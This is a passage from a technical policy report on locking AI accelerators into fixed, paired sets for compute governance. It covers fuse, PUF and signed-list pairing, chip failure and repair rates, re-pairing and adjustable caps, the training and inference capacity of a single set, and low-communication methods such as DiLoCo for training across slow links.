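The most permanent way to record a pairing is in fuses, tiny conductors that a strong current breaks for good. Antifuses start disconnected, and a high voltage connects them permanently. Petrie and Aarne propose embedding thousands or millions of antifuses in a chip as a way to disable it after tampering, but antifuses could also store a pairing.

The fuses need to hold only a 256-bit fingerprint of the list, and the list itself can sit in ordinary memory. At each start the chip calculates the list's fingerprint and compares it with the one in the fuses. If anyone has changed a name, the two no longer match. Burning more fuses wouldn't help the owner substitute another list, because a burnt fuse can't be restored. About half of the 256 bits are already burnt, and the new list's fingerprint would need a burnt bit in every one of those positions.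 The chance that a given list would fit is about 1 in 2¹²⁸.

Even the manufacturer could not write a new list into such a chip, but it could issue new firmware that skips the comparison. The pairing is therefore only as permanent as the code that reads the fuses. To make the pairing permanent, the designer would have to build the comparison into the circuits or into start-up code that nobody can replace.

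A physically unclonable function, or PUF, derives a secret key from accidental variation in the hardware, for example in a chip's memory cells. Nobody programs the key into the chip, and an attacker cannot find it by scanning a chip that is switched off. The PUF gives the chip an identity as permanent as its silicon but contains no information about peers, so the chip would have to use the key to seal a list of peers in ordinary memory. An owner couldn't forge the seal, but the chip's firmware could seal a new list whenever its rules allowed, so the list's permanence again depends on the firmware.

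Petrie and Aarne add that the chip has to reconstruct the key to use it, and that an attacker might then read it from the wires and registers it passes through. O'Gara and colleagues also describe PUFs based on a protective enclosure. Opening the enclosure changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer derive the key or decrypt what it has stored. If one enclosure contained the whole set, opening it would end the pairing, whether for an attack or a repair.

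The least permanent method is a signed list that the holder of the signing key can replace. Only the public key that the chip uses to check the signature has to be permanent. Ansari describes a design for a different mechanism that stores such keys in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are part of the pattern printed on the silicon. Mask ROM is the same in every chip of a design, so it could hold the signer's public key but not a pairing between particular chips.

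Research on offline licensing covers most of what a signed list would need. O'Gara and colleagues give three protections for a licence: a signature, a number that rises with every new licence so that nobody can reuse an old one, and the identity of the chip that may use it. A replaceable list of peers could have the same three. The chip would store the number of the last list it accepted in memory that survives a loss of power, and refuse any list with a lower number. O'Gara and colleagues suggest burning one fuse for each increase. This is practical only if the number rises rarely and stays small, as it would for a list that changes a few times a year.

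A signed list might also be the quickest method to introduce. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a minimal form of offline licensing delivered as a firmware update, and estimates that existing chips with certain fairly common security features could support it within a year. Checking a signed list takes similar cryptography. But a firmware update could not add a limiter to ports that have none, so it would supply only part of a fixed set.

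### How soon a set loses a chip

O'Gara and colleagues single out repair as a possible problem for fixed sets. Operators of large clusters regularly replace broken units, and a chip built to stop working when it detects an unfamiliar peer cannot easily distinguish a repair from an attack.

The size of the problem depends on three quantities: the number of chips in the set, n, the time in years, t, and the yearly replacement rate per chip, r. If r is constant, one chip is still in place after t years with a probability of exp(−rt). If chips fail independently of one another, the chance that all n are still in place is the product of n such terms:

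P(whole) = exp(−rt) × exp(−rt) × … = exp(−nrt)

At an illustrative replacement rate of 5 per cent per chip per year, a set of 8 chips has a probability of exp(−0.4), or 67 per cent, of still being whole after one year. For a set of 72, the probability is exp(−3.6), or 3 per cent. The average time until the first replacement is 1/(nr), which is two and a half years for the set of 8 and 101 days for the set of 72. After three years, 30 per cent of the smaller sets would be whole, and about 1 in 50,000 of the larger ones. Only sets of four or fewer chips would have at least an even chance of lasting three years intact.

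Real failures are neither independent nor constant in rate. A cooling leak or a power fault can damage several chips together, which leaves more sets intact than the formula predicts for the same average failure rate. New hardware also fails more often, as in the BlueLM cluster, so a constant rate fits better after burn-in. The formula counts only the accelerators, so it overestimates how many sets stay intact if the switches are members too. In an NVL72, that would make 81 devices that can break.

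### What the published failure rates measure

Studies of large clusters mostly count interruptions, the occasions on which a training job stops unexpectedly. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Meta recorded 419 of them in the 54 days of training its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 H100s. Scaled to a year, this is

(419 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 17%

per GPU. The same source cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, which again comes to between 17 and 18 per cent.

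*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports fewer interruptions in a later run on about 32,000 GPUs, at 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs in each server, that is a yearly rate of about 10.5 per cent per GPU. Hardware caused 78 per cent of these interruptions, but many of the hardware faults were outside the GPUs. Errors in the GPU's main memory caused 22.9 per cent of all interruptions, and faulty GPU computation caused 7.4 per cent. These and two rarer GPU faults together caused just under a third of all interruptions.

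| Events counted as replacements | Rate per GPU per year | 8 chips whole after one year | 72 chips whole after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interruptions, Llama 3 | 17% | 25% | 0.0004% |
| All interruptions, 32,000-GPU run | 10.5% | 43% | 0.05% |
| Hardware interruptions, 32,000-GPU run | 8.2% | 52% | 0.3% |
| Interruptions from those GPU and memory faults, 32,000-GPU run | 3.3% | 77% | 9% |

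All four rows probably overstate the danger to a fixed set, because the chip is often still usable after an interruption. *Leto* (2026), which proposes a way to resume training on surviving hardware, separates failures after which the same GPUs can carry on from those that require a reset, repair or replacement. It cites data from 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, where restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs, where a restart could resolve 73 per cent.

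If those shares applied to the Llama 3 run, between 4.7 and 13 per cent of GPUs a year would have had a failure that a restart could not fix. Fewer would have needed replacing, since some of those failures would need only a reset or a software fix. More memory errors do not necessarily mean more replacements either. *Leto* cites a finding that H100s have 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, but newer chips are also better at limiting the effects of such errors, so more of the errors stop a program without disabling the hardware.

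Repair figures are closer to the right input for the formula. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent per month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor. If these are rates per eight-GPU server, they equal 3 to 7.5 per cent per GPU per year, including faults in the rest of the server.

A replacement rate between 3 and 8 per cent therefore seems plausible, which includes the illustrative 5 per cent. The exact rate matters for a set of 8, which would have between a 53 and 79 per cent chance of staying whole for a year. It matters much less for a set of 72, whose chance is 12 per cent at best, so anyone who sells large fixed sets has to plan for broken members from the start.

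### Spare chips, smaller sets and whole replacements

One solution is to pair more chips than the owner needs. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, and idle spares fail as often as working chips, a set needs 7 spares to have a 95 per cent chance of still having 72 working chips after one year. For three years it needs 18 spares, or 25 per cent more chips than the owner needs. Petrie and Aarne discuss this kind of over-provisioning for enclosures that must stay sealed, and compare it with solid-state drives, which contain spare memory for the same reason. They expect it to be easier in a machine like the NVL72, where the GPUs connect through central switches, than in the grid of Google's TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

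With 18 spares, however, the owner has a 90-chip machine on the first day. The regulator could count the spares as part of N. Alternatively, the chips could determine which of them are active each time they start, and block any group larger than 72. The other 18 could still work as a separate small group, connected to the rest by the slow outside link.

More spares are also needed when each one can serve only one set. A hundred sets of 72 chips with 7 spares each would need 700 extra chips for one year. If any spare could replace any broken chip, about 400 would give a 95 per cent chance of covering all hundred sets. Ordinary clusters share spares in this way, and the *AIReSim* (2026) simulator can estimate how many a cluster needs for a given failure rate and recovery time.

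The cheapest option is to carry on with fewer chips. If 5 per cent of chips fail each year, a set of 72 would have about 62 working chips left after three years, or 86 per cent. Many owners could accept this for inference if their software can divide the work among an irregular number of chips. An owner who planned from the start to use only 64 of the 72 would have about a 99 per cent chance of still having enough after one year, but only about a 30 per cent chance after three. Small sets lose a larger share of their chips with each failure. If a model needs the memory of all eight chips in a set, the set can no longer run it once one chip breaks.

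Replacing the whole set when one chip fails keeps the lock simple but wastes the most hardware. A set of 72 would have its first failure after 101 days on average, and 71 working chips would then go back to the seller. If the seller had recorded the pairing in fuses, it could not put those chips into other sets, although it could offer them as a set of 71. A set of eight would waste less, because each failure would send back only seven working chips and failures would come every two and a half years on average.

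### Re-pairing and the adjustable cap

Authorised re-pairing would let the owner replace just the broken chip. O'Gara and colleagues list as an open research question whether a set's list of permitted chips can be updated securely. In principle, the procedure is simple. The owner reports the failure and sends the new chip's public key. The authority checks the key against the registry and signs a new list with one entry changed and a higher version number. Each chip verifies the signature, the version number and its own presence on the list, then stores the new list. If technicians replace a whole tray, four entries change at once.

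The authority cannot confirm remotely that the old chip is dead, but a false report would gain the owner little, because the removed chip still holds the old list and its former peers now reject that chip. If the owner delivers the new list to only some of the chips, the set splits into two groups with different lists, neither larger than the original set.

Waiting for approval might be a greater burden than the paperwork. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on up to 2,144 new accelerators, found that outside servicing schedules were the main limit on repair time, and that users reserved backup capacity against sudden disruptions. At the 5 per cent rate, a set of 72 chips would need 3.6 replacements a year. If each took 14 days, the set would be one chip short for about 50 days a year. It would lose only 0.2 per cent of its annual capacity if the other 71 chips kept working, but 14 per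 cent if the job needed all 72.

With re-pairing, whether the set stays at 72 chips depends on the policy of whoever holds the signing key, as it does with the adjustable cap. An authority that can replace one name on a list can also replace all 72, merge two sets, or sign a list with 7,200 names. The chips cannot distinguish a repair from an enlargement, because both are new lists with valid signatures.

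In O'Gara and colleagues' version of the adjustable cap, chips verify one another's identity, as in a fixed set, but each limits how many others it communicates with. Only a trusted entity such as a regulator can authorise a change to the limit, and it could set each owner's limit according to the activities that owner is permitted to carry out. The limit could apply to the total bandwidth between chips instead of their number. The chips check the cap periodically, and if it has been lowered they restrict or shut off communication with other chips. As in a fixed set, they should stop working if they detect unauthorised changes. For the cap to limit the whole cluster, the chips would also have to agree on which chips belong to it, since overlapping groups could otherwise form a chain.

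The cap makes repairs much easier because the owner can replace a dead chip with any genuine one without asking anybody, as long as the total stays within the limit. With re-pairing, the authority has to approve each specific replacement chip, which is more work for both sides but lets the authority keep a record of which chips are where.

An owner will gladly deliver a message that raises the cap but has every reason to block one that lowers it, so a reduction is reliable only if the existing permission expires. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes expiring permissions for AI chips in general. A security module on each chip would require an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A cap could expire in the same way and fall back to a low number. The owner would then depend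 on regular renewals, whereas a fused pairing needs no further contact with anyone.

It is unclear whether such changes can be made safe. O'Gara and colleagues ask whether flexible caps or lists of permitted chips can be built without weaknesses that moderately resourced attackers could exploit. A stolen or misused signing key is a danger for both the cap and re-pairing.

A compromise would be to fix the size of the set and let its members change. The manufacturer could burn a maximum of 72 into each chip's fuses, and the chip would reject any longer list, even a correctly signed one. The authority could then approve repairs but not enlargements, and someone who stole its key could only regroup chips into sets of up to 72. The manufacturer could also limit the number of updates. Each chip might have 20 more fuses and burn one with every new list, and once all 20 were burnt the set could not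 change again. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year, 20 updates would have about a 99 per cent chance of covering three years of replacements made one at a time. This design seems to keep most of what distinguishes a fixed set while allowing repairs, but nobody could raise the limit later if useful models came to need more than 72 chips.

### Resale and old chips

Permanent pairing would limit how second-hand chips could be used. An owner could sell 8 chips out of a set of 72 as a small cluster, and they would still work together at full speed because they hold the same list. But they could never be combined with chips from another set. Two old sets with 36 working chips each could not become one set of 72, and every sale or failure would leave smaller groups. Re-pairing would let a dealer combine them, if an authority still existed to sign the new list. A manufacturer that went out of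 business or stopped supporting an old product would leave the remaining sets as fixed as if it had used fuses.

Dealers may also try to rebuild the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. As a defence, they suggest pairing components, which would compare identifiers and would not work in new combinations. This would prevent such conversions, but also legitimate refurbishment.

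To know who has a set, the authority needs a record of sales. CNAS says that on-chip mechanisms in general would need some way to track who owns data-centre AI chips, with inspections where necessary. A fused set would still limit its new owner even if the record were wrong, but under re-pairing or a cap, an outdated record could lead the authority to approve changes for the wrong owner.

Permanence is easier to accept because chips have a fairly short working life at the frontier. O'Gara and colleagues assume a lifetime of around three years, or a new generation every two, and point out that regular replacement limits the damage from any flaw attackers discover. But an older chip can remain useful for less demanding work long afterwards, and a fused pairing would still restrict it when it was too slow to concern regulators.

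The same turnover determines when fixed sets could begin to matter, because chips already sold without the lock would remain in use. CNAS estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. For hardware changes built into the accelerator, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add them to all the leading designs. They add another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI, for the older generation to stop being useful for frontier development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day manufacturers start work.

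## What could a single set do on its own?

Once technicians have paired and installed a fixed set, it is effectively a separate computer. The owner can use it to train any model that its chips can handle in a reasonable time, and to run any model that fits in its memory.

### A set of 72 chips

NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, the Blackwell rack described earlier, is a good example because its 72 GPUs already share fast links. NVIDIA gives the rack's speed as 360 petaFLOPS, or 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, for calculations with 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. This best case assumes the chips skip numbers that are zero, which ordinary training does not allow. Without that shortcut, the speed is half as high. That works out to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per GPU, the same figure that the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis gives. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory, or 186 gigabytes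 per GPU.

Chips spend part of every training run waiting for data, so the example assumes that they achieve 40 per cent of their peak speed. Each chip then does 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, and the whole set does

72 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, this adds up to 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 44 years. The assumed 40 per cent may be a little low for a single set, because its chips are never delayed by a slower network between racks, but the run would still take 29 years at 60 per cent.

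A set of eight of these chips would have 1.5 terabytes of memory and do 8 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second. At that rate, it would do 6.2 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days and take 396 years to do 10²⁶. The HGX B200 server is an existing product close to this, though its chips are about 10 per cent slower, according to specifications from the hardware seller Exxact.

### Which training runs fit

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training Meta's smallest Llama 3 model took 7.2 × 10²³. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, and 3.8 × 10²⁵ for Llama 3.1-405B. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI.

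How long a set needs for these runs depends on the number format as well as the chip. Many developers now train partly with 8-bit numbers, which a Blackwell GPU processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The gap is wider in the newest racks. NVIDIA lists the Vera Rubin NVL72 at 288 petaFLOPS for 16-bit numbers and 1,260 for 8-bit, both without the shortcut for zeros. At 40 per cent of peak, one of these racks could do 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days of 8-bit training, seven times as much as the worked example. It might not reach 40 per cent, because faster arithmetic leaves the memory and links less time to supply the data.

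| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Set of 8, 16-bit | Set of 72, 16-bit | Vera Rubin set of 72, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Llama 3 model | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.9 years | 116 days | 17 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 13 years | 1.5 years | 76 days |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 83 years | 9 years | 1.3 years |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 150 years | 17 years | 2.4 years |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2,000 years | 220 years | 31 years |

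A single set cannot train a current frontier model. Epoch AI finds that the compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a frontier run in July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release, would take about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1,100 years on the 72-chip set. Runs above 10²⁶ FLOP are also becoming common. The first in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models of that size by the start of 2027. Developers rarely publish their compute, and Epoch AI's method of inferring it from benchmark scores was off by an average factor of 2.2 when tested, but an error of that size would not change the conclusion about frontier models.

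A single set could matter for smaller models, which are much closer to the limit. The set of 72 could train a model on the scale of the smallest Llama 3 in under four months. Under the common rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter (a token is a word fragment, about four characters of English), the 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP it can perform in 90 days is enough to train a model with 68 billion parameters. The set of eight could train one with 23 billion in the same time.

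A single set could train a more capable model if its owner accepted a longer training run. Rahman assumes that a developer evading regulation would accept up to two years, in which the 72-chip set could do 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3. A Vera Rubin set training with 8-bit numbers could do 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, more than Epoch estimates was used for GPT-4. By then frontier models would have improved, and the owner would have to replace broken chips or continue with fewer. But a regulator worried about a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help build weapons, would find little reassurance in the model being far behind the frontier.

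A single set can already exceed some legal thresholds. Rahman notes that a former American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in general, but above only 10²³ FLOP if the data were mostly biological sequences. The 72-chip set passes the lower threshold in 16 days and the eight-chip set in 145 days. Sastry and colleagues say that compute governance in general is limited by specialised models that are dangerous but need little compute, and they also advise against regulating small-scale compute. A fixed set does not prevent the training of such models unless it contains very few chips.

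Rahman also discusses a far stricter proposed international agreement. It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor training from 10²² FLOP, and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The 72-chip set is equivalent to about 180 H100s and even the set of eight to about 20, so both would need registration. The 72-chip set would take 161 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold.

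### Fine-tuning somebody else's model

The owner of a set could fine-tune a model that took far more compute to train than the set could supply. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller amount of data, for example to improve its coding. Anyone can download Llama 3.1-405B, which Rahman describes as the largest openly published model by training compute. Training it took 68 times as much compute as the set could supply in 90 days.

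Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Fine-tuning all 405 billion parameters on a billion tokens, roughly 750 million words, therefore takes

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The 72-chip set could do this in less than ten hours. It also has enough memory for the parameters, the gradient and some running averages, all of which the chips have to hold during training. In one of Rahman's simulated configurations, 50 chips with 80 gigabytes each hold a model of 250 billion parameters, which works out to 16 bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, Llama 3.1-405B would need 6.5 terabytes, about half the set's memory.

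A set of eight chips is too small to train every parameter of a 405-billion-parameter model, since its 1.5 terabytes of memory can hold only 93 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. Its owner could instead leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small number of additional ones. The model would then need little more memory than it does for inference, about 405 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and training on a billion tokens would take at most three and a half days. This usually can't change a model as extensively as training every parameter, but it is often enough to adapt the model to a particular task.

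The proposed agreement would ban fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to train Llama 3.1-405B on another 41 billion tokens, which the 72-chip set could do in 16 days. Rahman thinks fine-tuning a large model after its initial training is a relatively easy way to improve its reasoning and coding. Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training favours the better ones, also suits a fixed set, because much of the work is inference.

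A fixed set could stop its owner from creating a frontier model, but not from modifying one that a developer had published or a thief had stolen. This is a serious limitation, and it means the set's value for safety depends partly on how well developers protect their most capable models and on which ones they release.

### Memory and traffic in inference

Consider a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at one byte each. The parameters fill 500 gigabytes, which would fit on three of the chips. Each conversation needs memory as well. Calculating a new token requires intermediate results from all the earlier ones, and the chips store these results to avoid repeating the work. The amount depends on the model's design. If the model has 100 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 1,024 one-byte numbers per token, the stored context grows by

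100 × 2 × 1,024 = 204,800 bytes per token

A conversation of 10,000 tokens, or about 7,500 words, takes up 2 gigabytes of memory. After loading the parameters, the 72-chip set has room for about 6,300 such conversations, and the set of eight has room for 480. Conversations of 100,000 tokens each take ten times as much memory, so the sets can hold only 630 and 48 of them. Some models use designs that need several times less memory per conversation. The host processors in a GB200 rack have another 17 terabytes of slower memory, where the operator could keep about 8,300 of the shorter conversations while their users were away.

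Memory also limits speed. To add one token to every conversation, the chips have to read the parameters and all the stored context. The rack's GPU memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading all 13.4 terabytes takes 23 milliseconds. A full set could add at most 43 tokens per second to each of its 6,300 conversations, or 270,000 in total. Real systems fall short of this, and 100,000 tokens per second is a reasonable round figure for a busy set.

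The set could do the arithmetic fast enough if the model were a mixture of experts, a common design that divides much of the model into many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. Suppose the model uses 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token. At two operations per parameter, each token takes 10¹¹ FLOP, so producing 100,000 tokens per second would take about a seventh of the set's useful speed.

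At about four bytes per token, the text leaving the set amounts to

100,000 × 4 × 8 = 3.2 million bits per second

or about 3 megabits, which many home internet connections could carry. Incoming text can be heavier, because users often submit long documents and ask for short answers. If the set did nothing except process prompts, its useful speed would allow about 720,000 tokens per second, or 23 megabits. Images and video take up much more space than text, so a company that generates video would need a faster outside link.

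A model's parameters are the largest thing most operators would need to bring into the set. Loading half a terabyte takes 67 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and 4.6 days at 10 megabits per second. An operator who keeps a copy on drives inside the set has to load each model only once, so the delay would mainly affect companies that change models often or rent their chips to many customers. Fine-tuned versions would load faster if they consisted only of additional parameters. A 5-gigabyte addition would take 67 minutes at 10 megabits per second.

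### What large operators would lose

The simplest way to serve many users is to put a full copy of the model on every set and send each request to a set with free capacity, so that only text crosses the outside links. But companies that serve very large models use their hardware more efficiently with other arrangements, some of which send far more data. The table gives the traffic in the example at 100,000 tokens per second. The figures are for a model that represents each token between layers as a list of 8,192 one-byte numbers and sends each token to eight experts in every layer.

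| What crosses to another set | Data per token | Traffic at 100,000 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 4 bytes | 3.2 Mb/s |
| One handover between two halves of a model | 8 kB | 6.6 Gb/s |
| Stored context | 205 kB | 164 Gb/s |
| Exchanges with experts in every layer | 13 MB | 10,500 Gb/s |

The most demanding arrangement spreads a model's experts over many chips, with only a few on each. In every layer, the chips send each token's numbers to the experts that need them and collect the results. With eight experts, 100 layers and traffic in both directions, this comes to 13 megabytes per token. SemiAnalysis attributes the GB200 rack's strength with large mixture-of-experts models to its ability to spread experts over dozens of chips without using the slower network between racks. A fixed set consisting of the whole rack would keep this advantage. A set of eight chips would have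 to hold all the experts itself, leaving less memory for conversations, and a model whose experts did not fit would need a different arrangement.

The model could be divided by layers, with one set computing the first half and sending its results to a second set. Each token requires only one 8-kilobyte transfer from the first set to the second. This traffic would just fit within the higher of the two suggested outside limits, 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second, if that limit applied to the whole set. At 10 megabits per second, the two sets together could process only about 150 tokens per second. A high outside limit would let owners of small sets serve larger models, but it would also make joint training easier.

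Many operators also use separate groups of chips to process prompts and generate answers. Chips can process all the tokens of a prompt together, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed, but they have to generate an answer one token at a time, which depends mostly on memory speed. If the same chips do both jobs, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Separate groups avoid this, but the group that processes a prompt has to send the stored context to the group that generates the answer.

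The 72-chip set could split this work internally, for example with 24 chips processing prompts and 48 generating answers. Each group would need its own copy of the parameters, but two copies take up only 1 of the set's 13.4 terabytes of memory. In a set of eight chips, two copies would fill two thirds of the memory, leaving half as much room for conversations as a single copy would. Moving the context for a 10,000-token prompt between sets would take 41 milliseconds over an ordinary data-centre link, 2 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, and more than four hours at 1 megabit per second.

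The newest hardware extends this separation across racks. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* reports that NVIDIA's design uses three kinds of chip for the main computing work, each suited to a different phase. NVIDIA recommends pairing the Vera Rubin rack with racks of Groq 3 LPX chips, and projects large gains in throughput for the same power. If a fixed set ended at the edge of the GPU rack, its owner could not use this combination properly. To allow it, the list of peers would have to include the LPX chips, and a regulator would have to decide how to count them.

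Stored context also moves when a user returns to an earlier conversation. In an ordinary data centre, the operator can retrieve it from shared storage and continue on any free machine. With fixed sets, the operator would have to send the user back to the same set, which may be busy, or recalculate the context on another. The text of a 10,000-token conversation is only 40 kilobytes, and processing it takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 14 milliseconds at the 72-chip set's useful speed. That is quicker than moving the stored results over an ordinary data-centre link. Very long conversations take disproportionately more computation, because the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones grows faster than the length of the text. The extra work would be noticeable for an operator running AI agents that repeatedly return to long histories, but probably not for a chatbot service with short conversations.

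### How many chips to allow

These losses are an argument for large sets. Nine sets of eight have the same number of chips as one set of 72, but each needs its own copy of the parameters. With the 500-billion-parameter model, the nine sets together have room for about 4,300 conversations of 10,000 tokens, 31 per cent fewer than the single large set. With a model twice the size and the same stored context per token, they have room for 65 per cent fewer than the large set. A model somewhat larger than that would not fit in a set of eight at one byte per parameter.

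Training capacity rises in the same proportion as memory. The table uses the worked example's chips at 16 bits, with half the memory reserved for parameters at one byte each.

| Chips | Memory | Largest model to serve | Training in 90 days | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 TB | 0.7 trillion parameters | 6.2 × 10²² FLOP | 396 years |
| 16 | 3.0 TB | 1.5 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 198 years |
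| 72 | 13.4 TB | 6.7 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ | 44 years |
| 128 | 23.8 TB | 12 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 25 years |
| 1,152 | 214 TB | 107 trillion | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 years |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that efficient inference takes between dozens and low hundreds of well-connected chips. A set in the lower part of that range, up to about 128 chips, would serve very large models but be far too small for a frontier training run. Optical links might make sets of 1,152 chips practical, but a limit that high offers much less protection, because such a set could do 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, slightly more than Rahman's figure for GPT-5.

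Adding chips to a set increases both its memory and its training capacity, but switching to a different chip can increase memory alone. The GB300, a later version of the Blackwell rack, has the same speed at 16 bits as the GB200, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives its usable memory as 278 gigabytes per chip, about 50% more than the GB200's. A set of 48 GB300 chips would therefore have roughly the same memory as the 72-chip GB200 set, with a third less training capacity. A manufacturer could go further and design a chip for fixed sets with plenty of memory and slower arithmetic, although it would take longer to process prompts.

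In the next generation, by contrast, a Rubin GPU has only slightly more memory than a GB300, at 288 gigabytes, but is three and a half times as fast at 8 bits. To keep the 8-bit training ceiling of a 72-chip GB200 set, a regulator would have to reduce the set to 20 Rubin chips. Its memory would then fall from 13.4 to 5.8 terabytes, just as the models customers wanted to run were getting larger.

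## Can separate sets train one model over slow links?

O'Gara and colleagues call high-bandwidth communication between accelerators a key requirement for training state-of-the-art AI systems, and fixed sets depend on that requirement. But since 2023 researchers have developed training methods that exchange hundreds of times less data. An owner with many fixed sets might use these methods to train one model over the slow links between them. The largest published experiment trained a model with 72 billion parameters on up to 20 separate groups of chips. A frontier run would need hundreds of large sets, and nobody has published a test with that many groups.

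### Training with fewer exchanges

In ordinary data-parallel training, groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and average their gradients at every step. Large companies already do this between whole clusters. According to the engineering notes *multicluster training*, Google has placed one copy of a model in each "superpod" of its TPUs and used data parallelism between superpods. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* says NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

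Companies that do this lay dedicated optical fibre between their sites. The same method is impractical over slow links. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each update would take 8 days to exchange, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

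Local-update training reduces the number of exchanges. The best-known version is DiLoCo (for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Applied to K fixed sets, it would work like this:

1. Every set starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each set trains its own copy for H steps on its own data and exchanges nothing with the others. Set k ends up with parameters θ_k.
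3. The set calculates how far its copy has moved: Δ_k = θ − θ_k.
4. It compresses this change and sends it through the outside link.
5. The sets average their changes: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_K) / K.
6. Each set updates θ with the average, loads the result, and returns to step 2.

In step 6, a second optimiser treats the averaged change as a gradient and adds momentum, so part of each update carries over into the next. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) notes that DiLoCo's developers got much better models this way than by simply averaging the parameters.

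The result differs from ordinary training because each copy learns only from its own data during the H steps, so the copies drift apart. A larger H reduces traffic further but allows more drift.

Compression in step 4 can take two forms. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16 or 32. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest. Both lose information, so many systems also use error feedback, in which each group keeps whatever it left out and adds it to its next change.

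Plain DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but still sends the whole change at once, while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them in turn. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and apply the average a few steps late. This spreads the traffic evenly over time, which suits a link with a fixed speed limit.

### How fast the outside link has to be

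A short calculation gives only a rough estimate of the speed each set needs. The calculation is this report's own, not a published result.

Take a dense model, which uses all its P parameters for every token. The sets together perform F useful FLOP per second, and each step processes D tokens across all of them. At about six operations per parameter for each token, H steps last

t = 6PDH / F seconds

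In that time the sets have to complete one exchange. They would typically form a ring. Each set passes pieces of its change to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. The finished averages then travel around the ring once more. Each set therefore sends almost two numbers per parameter, or 2bP bits in total if each number takes b bits. Dividing the data by the time gives the outside speed per set:

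B = 2bP / (6PDH / F) = bF / (3HD)

The number of parameters cancels out, because a dense model twice the size has twice as much to send, but its H steps also take twice as long.

If ten of the 72-chip sets from the earlier example train a model with 400 billion parameters, they perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in total. With D at 40 million tokens, each step takes 133 seconds, and 100 steps take 3.7 hours. At b = 4, each set must send 3.2 trillion bits (400 gigabytes) in that time, which requires 240 megabits per second. With 1,000 sets, the same 100 steps take 133 seconds, so each set needs 24 gigabits per second.

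These values are plausible but not conservative. Google DeepMind has tested 4-bit exchanges, and the INTELLECT-1 training run took 100 steps between exchanges. Epoch AI gives the largest batch in DeepSeek-V3's training as 63 million tokens, more than the 40 million assumed here.

| Sets of 72 chips | Compute in 90 days (FLOP) | Ordinary training, dense model | Local-update training, dense model | Local-update training, model using a tenth of its parameters |
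|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 96 Gb/s | 240 Mb/s | 2.4 Gb/s |
| 100 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 960 Gb/s | 2.4 Gb/s | 24 Gb/s |
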